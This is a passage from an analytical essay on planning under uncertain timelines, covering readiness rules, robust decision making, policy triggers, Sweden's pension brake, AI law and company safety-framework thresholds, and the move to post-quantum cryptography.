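If L is nine times E, the planner should be ready by the date at which there is a 10% chance that the event has already happened. By the same reasoning, the grid planner should cover demand up to the 80th percentile when a shortage costs four times as much as idle capacity.

The table applies the rule to an event with a median date six years away. The two forecasts are lognormal, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.8 in natural logarithms.

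| Cost of a late year | Be ready by the | Narrower forecast (0.4) | Wider forecast (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-ninth of an early year | 90th percentile | 10.0 years | 16.7 years |
| The same | Median | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 3 times an early year | 25th percentile | 4.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 9 times an early year | 10th percentile | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 99 times an early year | 1st percentile | 2.4 years | 0.9 years |

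A wider forecast with the same median is a reason to act earlier if acting too late is the worse mistake, and to wait longer if acting too early is worse. Uncertainty about timing is therefore not an argument for or against acting until planners have judged which mistake is worse.

Planning for the median can more than double the expected cost. With the wider forecast and L nine times E, being ready at the median of six years has an expected cost of 14.8E, compared with 6.7E for being ready at 2.2 years.

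The rule gives the date by which to be ready, so the work has to start earlier. Under the narrower forecast, a three-year programme must begin within about seven months. Under the wider one, it should have begun ten months ago, and the planner's best remaining option is to start now and look for ways to shorten it.

The rule works only when costs build up steadily, so it fails for an irreversible loss. Suppose the event causes a single loss K if it arrives before the planner is ready, and being ready early costs E a year. The planner should then be ready once the yearly chance of the event, given that it hasn't happened yet, reaches E/K. If K equals 50 years of early costs, that threshold is 2% a year. The chance reaches 2% after about 2.2 years under the narrower forecast and after about eight months under the wider one. If K has no limit, the formula implies being ready immediately at any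 price, so it can't guide a planner with a limited budget.

The harm from delay may also grow faster than the delay itself. If being two years late is four times as bad as being one year late, no single percentile gives the best date, and the planner has to calculate the expected loss for each date. The rule also needs a probability distribution, which advisers may disagree about. Each adviser can work out their own date, and if every date minus the lead time has already passed, they can start work without resolving the disagreement.

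### Testing a plan against many futures

When forecast dates differ widely, planners can look for a plan that does tolerably well under every distribution or scenario they take seriously. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed one method for this, robust decision making, which reverses the usual order of work by starting with a proposed plan and then searching for the futures in which it fails.

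Suppose a country's data centres will need 7, 10, 12 or 17 TWh of electricity in 2035, roughly a hundredth of the IEA's four global cases. In illustrative units, each TWh of idle capacity costs 1 and each TWh of shortage costs 4. The planner can build for 10 TWh, build for 17, or build for 10 and pay 1 for land and permits to add up to 7 more later. Each TWh added this way costs an extra 0.5.

The first step is to work out the cost of every plan in every future. The second is to calculate each plan's regret in each future, which is how much more the plan costs than the best plan for that future. The table shows regret in parentheses.

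| Demand in 2035 | Build for 10 | Build for 17 | Build for 10 with an option on 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 TWh | 3 (0) | 10 (7) | 4 (1) |
| 10 TWh | 0 (0) | 7 (7) | 1 (1) |
| 12 TWh | 8 (6) | 5 (3) | 2 (0) |
| 17 TWh | 28 (28) | 0 (0) | 4.5 (4.5) |

The option is best in only one of the four futures, but its regret never exceeds 4.5. The third step is to look for conditions where it fails by varying what the table held fixed. If demand reaches 17 TWh and only half of the extra capacity arrives in time, the cost rises from 4.5 to almost 17. The plan therefore does badly when demand grows fast and construction is slow. Real studies run thousands of combinations and use statistical software to find which conditions tend to make a plan fail.

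In the fourth step, the planner repairs the plan, perhaps by ordering transformers early, and tests it again. The planner then returns to probabilities, but has to judge only one. If demand turns out to be 12 TWh or less, the option saves about 5 on average compared with building for 17 TWh, so the planner should build for 17 TWh only if the chance of the damaging combination is above roughly 23%. Advisers who cannot agree on a full distribution may still agree on whether that chance is above 23%.

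The method has a real weakness, which is that somebody has to choose the futures. A danger that nobody includes can't break the plan.

### Pathways, triggers and expiry dates

An option is useful only if the planner notices when to use it. **Adaptive pathways**, a method Dutch water planners helped develop, specifies this in advance. The planner lists possible actions, works out the conditions under which each would stop being good enough, and maps which later actions each one leaves open. The planner then starts with a step that doesn't close off too many. London's long-term flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, works this way. It links major decisions to how far the sea has risen, so faster warming brings them forward without anyone having to forecast the year.

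A trigger is the observable condition that starts the next action. A usable one names the indicator, the level, who measures it and how often, what happens next and by when. The level has to be low enough to leave time to respond. If the indicator doubles every d months, and k months can pass between reaching the trigger and being ready, then

trigger level = level that must not catch the planner unready / 2^(k/d)

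Suppose a government wants a programme running before AI can complete half of the technical tasks that take a person a year, which means a METR time horizon of 2,000 hours. It checks the figure every six months and needs a year to set up the programme, so it must allow 18 months (k = 18). If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they will double five times in that period, and the trigger for starting setup should be about 63 hours. If they double every seven months, the trigger should be about 340 hours. If the measured horizon could be too low by a factor of two, the lower trigger falls to about 31 hours. The current figure is 27 hours, so a cautious government would start almost at once.

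If the government sets the trigger at 63 hours and growth is slow, the programme will be ready at least 17 months early. If it sets the trigger at 340 hours and growth is fast, the programme could be about nine months late. Being late is nine times as bad as being early, so the lower trigger is clearly better. The government could also check every three months and cut the set-up time to six months. That would raise the fast-growth trigger to about 350 hours and remove most of the need to know the growth rate.

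Sunset and review clauses cover changes that nobody has thought to measure. A law with a sunset clause expires unless legislators renew it, while a law with a review clause continues unless they change it. The choice should depend on which default would do less harm. A sunset suits an emergency power or a reporting rule that may become pointless, but it is dangerous for a protection that people will still need. An expiry date also does not guarantee serious reconsideration. The US Congress set 16 provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire and later made 14 of them permanent.

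### Sweden's pension brake

Sweden has tested an automatic trigger on its national pension system. Workers pay 16% of their earnings into notional accounts, which grow in line with average earnings but hold no matching investments, because the money pays today's pensioners. *Financial and Inter-generational Balance* (Settergren, 2003) describes a design that can meet its obligations at a fixed contribution rate whatever happens to the population or the economy. Because the contribution rate is fixed, the value of pensions has to adjust instead.

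The indicator is a balance ratio:

balance ratio = (value of contributions + buffer funds) / pension liabilities

When the ratio falls below 1, a "brake" slows the growth of workers' accounts and of pensions already in payment. When the ratio recovers, both grow faster until they catch up. *Improving Sweden's Automatic Pension Adjustment Mechanism* (Barr and Diamond, 2011) explains that the calculation uses recent data and no long projection. This protects it from the errors in fertility and life expectancy that built up in the American projections. Social Security has no such gradual correction before its reserves run out.

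The financial crisis of 2008 triggered the brake for the first time. Sundén (2009), in *The Swedish Pension System and the Economic Crisis*, reports that the buffer funds, which held about 60% of their money in shares, lost 21.3% that year. The ratio fell from 1.0026 to 0.9672. Officials published it in March 2009, and the rules called for a cut in January 2010. The brake would have cut pensions by 3.3%, and slow wage growth was already cutting them by 1.3%, for a total cut of about 4.6%. Pensions had risen by 4.5% the year before.

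The five parties behind the system began discussing a change almost as soon as they saw the figure. In October 2009 parliament agreed to value the buffer funds at a three-year average instead of their latest market price. This raised the ratio to 0.9826 and reduced the 2010 cut to 3.0%, but it made the later adjustments harsher. Projections at the time showed pensions in 2012 at 6.2% below their 2009 level, compared with 5.5% under the old rule. Several agencies objected that averaging made the ratio a less accurate measure of the system's health.

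Pensions fell in 2010 and 2011 and became an election issue, according to the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report 2010* (2011). Svenska Dagbladet's *Pensions should turn less* (2015) reported that a cross-party group had agreed in 2015 to change the brake again from 2017, because pensions kept rising one year and falling the next. In 2019 assets exceeded liabilities by SEK 758 billion, a ratio of 1.0802, though the Swedish Pensions Agency's *Orange Report* attributes that year's result mainly to growth in the buffer funds.

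The trigger worked, in that Swedish politicians cut pensions shortly before an election. They reduced the brake's effect in the first year by about half, but they didn't cancel it. An ordinary vote to cut pensions would probably have failed, although nobody can test that.

The brake's design had faults that better testing might have caught. Barr and Diamond point out that low wage growth and a low balance ratio tend to occur together, so the two cuts in 2010 were not a coincidence. The brake also treats workers and pensioners unequally. In their example of two years of braking and two of catching up, a worker ends slightly ahead because the faster growth in the catch-up years also applies to contributions made during the brake. A pensioner gets smaller payments for three years and never recovers the difference. Barr and Diamond propose applying the brake to only a fifth of wage growth for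 people already retired, which in 2010 would have reduced a cut of about 4.5% to 1.9%.

Sweden's remedy for a noisy indicator, averaging three yearly readings, would be too slow for AI. When the readings are averaged on a logarithmic scale, the result describes the situation one year ago, a delay that is tolerable for pension funds. AI triggers need several measurements taken close together, or a lower threshold that allows for the noise.

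### AI laws and company frameworks

The table compares what triggers duties under four AI laws and three company safety frameworks, and when they require a review. FLOP are the arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| | What starts the duties | What forces another look |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fixed dates, plus 10²⁵ FLOP for models presumed to pose systemic risk | Yearly checks of some lists; a full review by August 2029, then every four years |
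| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Yearly review of company frameworks and of the legal definitions; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | A start date of 1 January 2027 and revenue above $500 million | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A start date in 2027 for large frontier developers | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
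| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability thresholds and judgements of overall risk | Risk reports every three to six months |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "High" and "critical" capability levels | Tests of major new models |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | "Critical capability levels", with earlier alert levels | Regular testing against the alert levels |

Legal duties with fixed start dates let companies hire staff and auditors in time, but the dates stay the same whether AI speeds up or stalls. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028. At the recent pace, AI systems' time horizons would be at least ten times today's by then. Dates also slip. The EU's main rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay because technical standards weren't ready. Under its proposal, the duties would start once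 the standards were available, or in December 2027 at the latest for the largest group of uses. This structure is sensible because the final date prevents late standards from postponing the duties indefinitely.

**Compute and revenue thresholds** are easy to check, and a developer knows its training compute before it knows what the model can do. But both measure danger only indirectly. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ in about two years. It would then fall well below California's threshold with the same abilities. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission change its threshold and designate models that fall below it. A revenue threshold spares small firms the paperwork, but misses a well-funded start-up that builds a powerful model before it has many customers.

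**Capability triggers** are tied directly to the danger, so they suit uncertain timing best, but they depend on tests that are hard to run and interpret. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, though it had not established that the model did. That is the right way to handle an imprecise test when acting late is worse than acting early. It applies the readiness rule to a threshold instead of a date.

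In a more serious case, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The trigger therefore changed what the company did, though it still planned to release the rest of the model broadly. For this level, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework called for safeguards during development as well as at release. Outsiders who see only the release can't tell whether the development safeguards were in place in time.

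SB 53 combines the approaches. It covers companies based on their compute and revenue, then requires them to publish the capability thresholds they use and follow their own frameworks. This avoids writing a technical test into law that would soon be out of date, but it lets each company set its own thresholds.

### Do reviews keep up?

The next table shows how much time horizons would grow between reviews at the two doubling times that a planner can currently defend.

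| Time between reviews | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 4 years | 10,000-fold | 120-fold |

A review every three to six months is about right for a company that can act within weeks. A yearly review is too slow on its own if growth stays fast, and a four-yearly one can do little more than tidy up the law afterwards. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. If they are right, a yearly review could miss the whole period in which preparation was possible. (Some of the signatories sell cyber defences or the models that make them necessary, so they aren't neutral judges of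 the urgency.)

Legislatures can't rewrite a statute every quarter, and companies couldn't comply if they did. It makes more sense to keep the main duties stable and let a regulator adjust thresholds within limits, with a new model or a serious incident triggering an early review. California and New York already require fast reporting, but neither law has a mechanism like Sweden's brake that would automatically change the rules when the reports are bad.

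### The move to post-quantum cryptography

Planners have spent years preparing internet security for large quantum computers without knowing when one will be built. Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key, or check a digital signature, without already sharing a secret. Its most common forms rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with problems that should be too hard for both quantum and ordinary computers.

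A new cryptographic standard usually takes 10 to 20 years to reach full use, according to *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft from the US standards agency NIST. The draft also gives a rule known as Mosca's theorem. If data must stay secret for X years, switching to the new standard takes Y years, and a quantum computer that can break current encryption is Z years away, then X + Y must not exceed Z. X matters because spies can store encrypted messages now and read them later. A signature only has to be secure when someone checks it, so for most signatures X is zero.

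Under Mosca's theorem, data is at risk if X, the years it must stay secret, plus Y, the years needed to migrate to quantum-safe encryption, exceeds Z, the years until a quantum computer can break current encryption. The theorem treats Z as a known number, but a planner has only a distribution. Suppose X is 5, Y is 7, and Z is lognormal with a median of 15 years and a log standard deviation of 0.5. The planner has three years to spare if Z is at its median, but is already four years late if Z is at its 10th percentile, 7.9 years.

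A 2022 presidential memorandum set a distant goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by 2035. An order in January 2025 called for adoption of post-quantum cryptography "as soon as practicable", but a new administration removed that call five months later (Livesay, 2025, *Trump administration revises post-quantum cryptography taskings in new cyber EO*). In *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, Google then set a 2029 date for its own switch, citing progress in quantum hardware and error correction and lower estimates of the resources needed to break current encryption. In June 2026 the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) gave the most important civilian federal systems until the end of 2030 to change how they establish keys and until the end of 2031 to change signatures. Changing the keys first fits the logic of Mosca's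 theorem, since only the keys protect data that someone may be storing to decrypt later.

These dates all concerned quantum computers, but the next surprise came from AI. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other federal offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but wanted faster upgrades. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Eight large technology companies backed the guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

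Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies are moving their own switch from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. They have not published the methods or named the algorithms.

The findings show how much a plan can lose by depending on one cause, though they don't show that 2035 was a bad forecast of quantum computers. The deadline followed progress in quantum hardware, and the published schedules didn't link it to advances in ordinary mathematics. A warning came in July, when Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, though it affected no system in production.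 A trigger such as "AI finds a major new attack on a serious cryptographic scheme" would have gone off four months before the December announcements. Picking that trigger from all the others in 2024 would have been much harder than writing it now.

Some of the earlier preparation helped anyway. The replacement standards already existed, and a rule that vendors had known about for years required new purchases for national security systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. That deadline had looked early, but it was now useful and only 30 days away.

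The replacements aren't certain to last either. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that research Anthropic published on 30 November weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards without breaking them in practice, and left the company "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warns against confusing this research with the undisclosed findings, which are separate. It is therefore more robust to invest in being able to replace any algorithm quickly. An organisation that knows where it uses cryptography, and can swap it without rebuilding its systems, is better placed whichever method fails next.

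Hybrid schemes, another hedge, combine an old and a new algorithm and are designed to stay secure as long as either one does. Moody and colleagues caution that they add complexity and usually require a second switch later. Rushing a change can also introduce new faults. According to Otto, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations with sensitive data to move faster, but advised most users to take a "measured approach".

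### Delay, late triggers and rewritten rules

Wide ranges can give officials an excuse to wait. A minister who hears "between 2028 and 2045" may plan for 2045. When acting too late would do more harm than acting too early, waiting is a mistake, but that doesn't stop anyone from postponing a difficult decision. It helps to attach a dated first step to every wide forecast, such as an inventory of systems or a list of trained staff, and to publish the expected losses from waiting beside the range. A trigger should also have a final date, after which the action starts even if the indicator hasn't moved.

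The complaint that triggers come too late is harder to answer. A trigger can be set low enough to allow for growth, noise and slow officials, but it only works if somebody can see the indicator. The December findings came from models that the public couldn't use, and the companies reported them to the government privately. A trigger based on published results would have missed them. For the most dangerous abilities, governments therefore need either access to tests of unreleased models or a rule that companies must report when a model crosses a threshold. Even then, some harms may arrive without measurable warning, and only protections already in place would help against those.

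Those in charge can also rewrite a trigger when it becomes inconvenient, as Sweden did within a year. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise not to train more powerful models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Such changes may be understandable under competition, but a threshold that moves whenever a competitor approaches it gives little assurance to anyone planning around it.

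Rules sometimes need rewriting to correct mistakes, so the better test of a change is when it takes effect. A change that applies only from the next measurement can fix a bad indicator without cancelling action already due. Sweden's 2009 change would have failed this test. SB 53 takes a weaker approach, requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days. Companies can still loosen their rules, but legislators could use a published change as a trigger for their own action.
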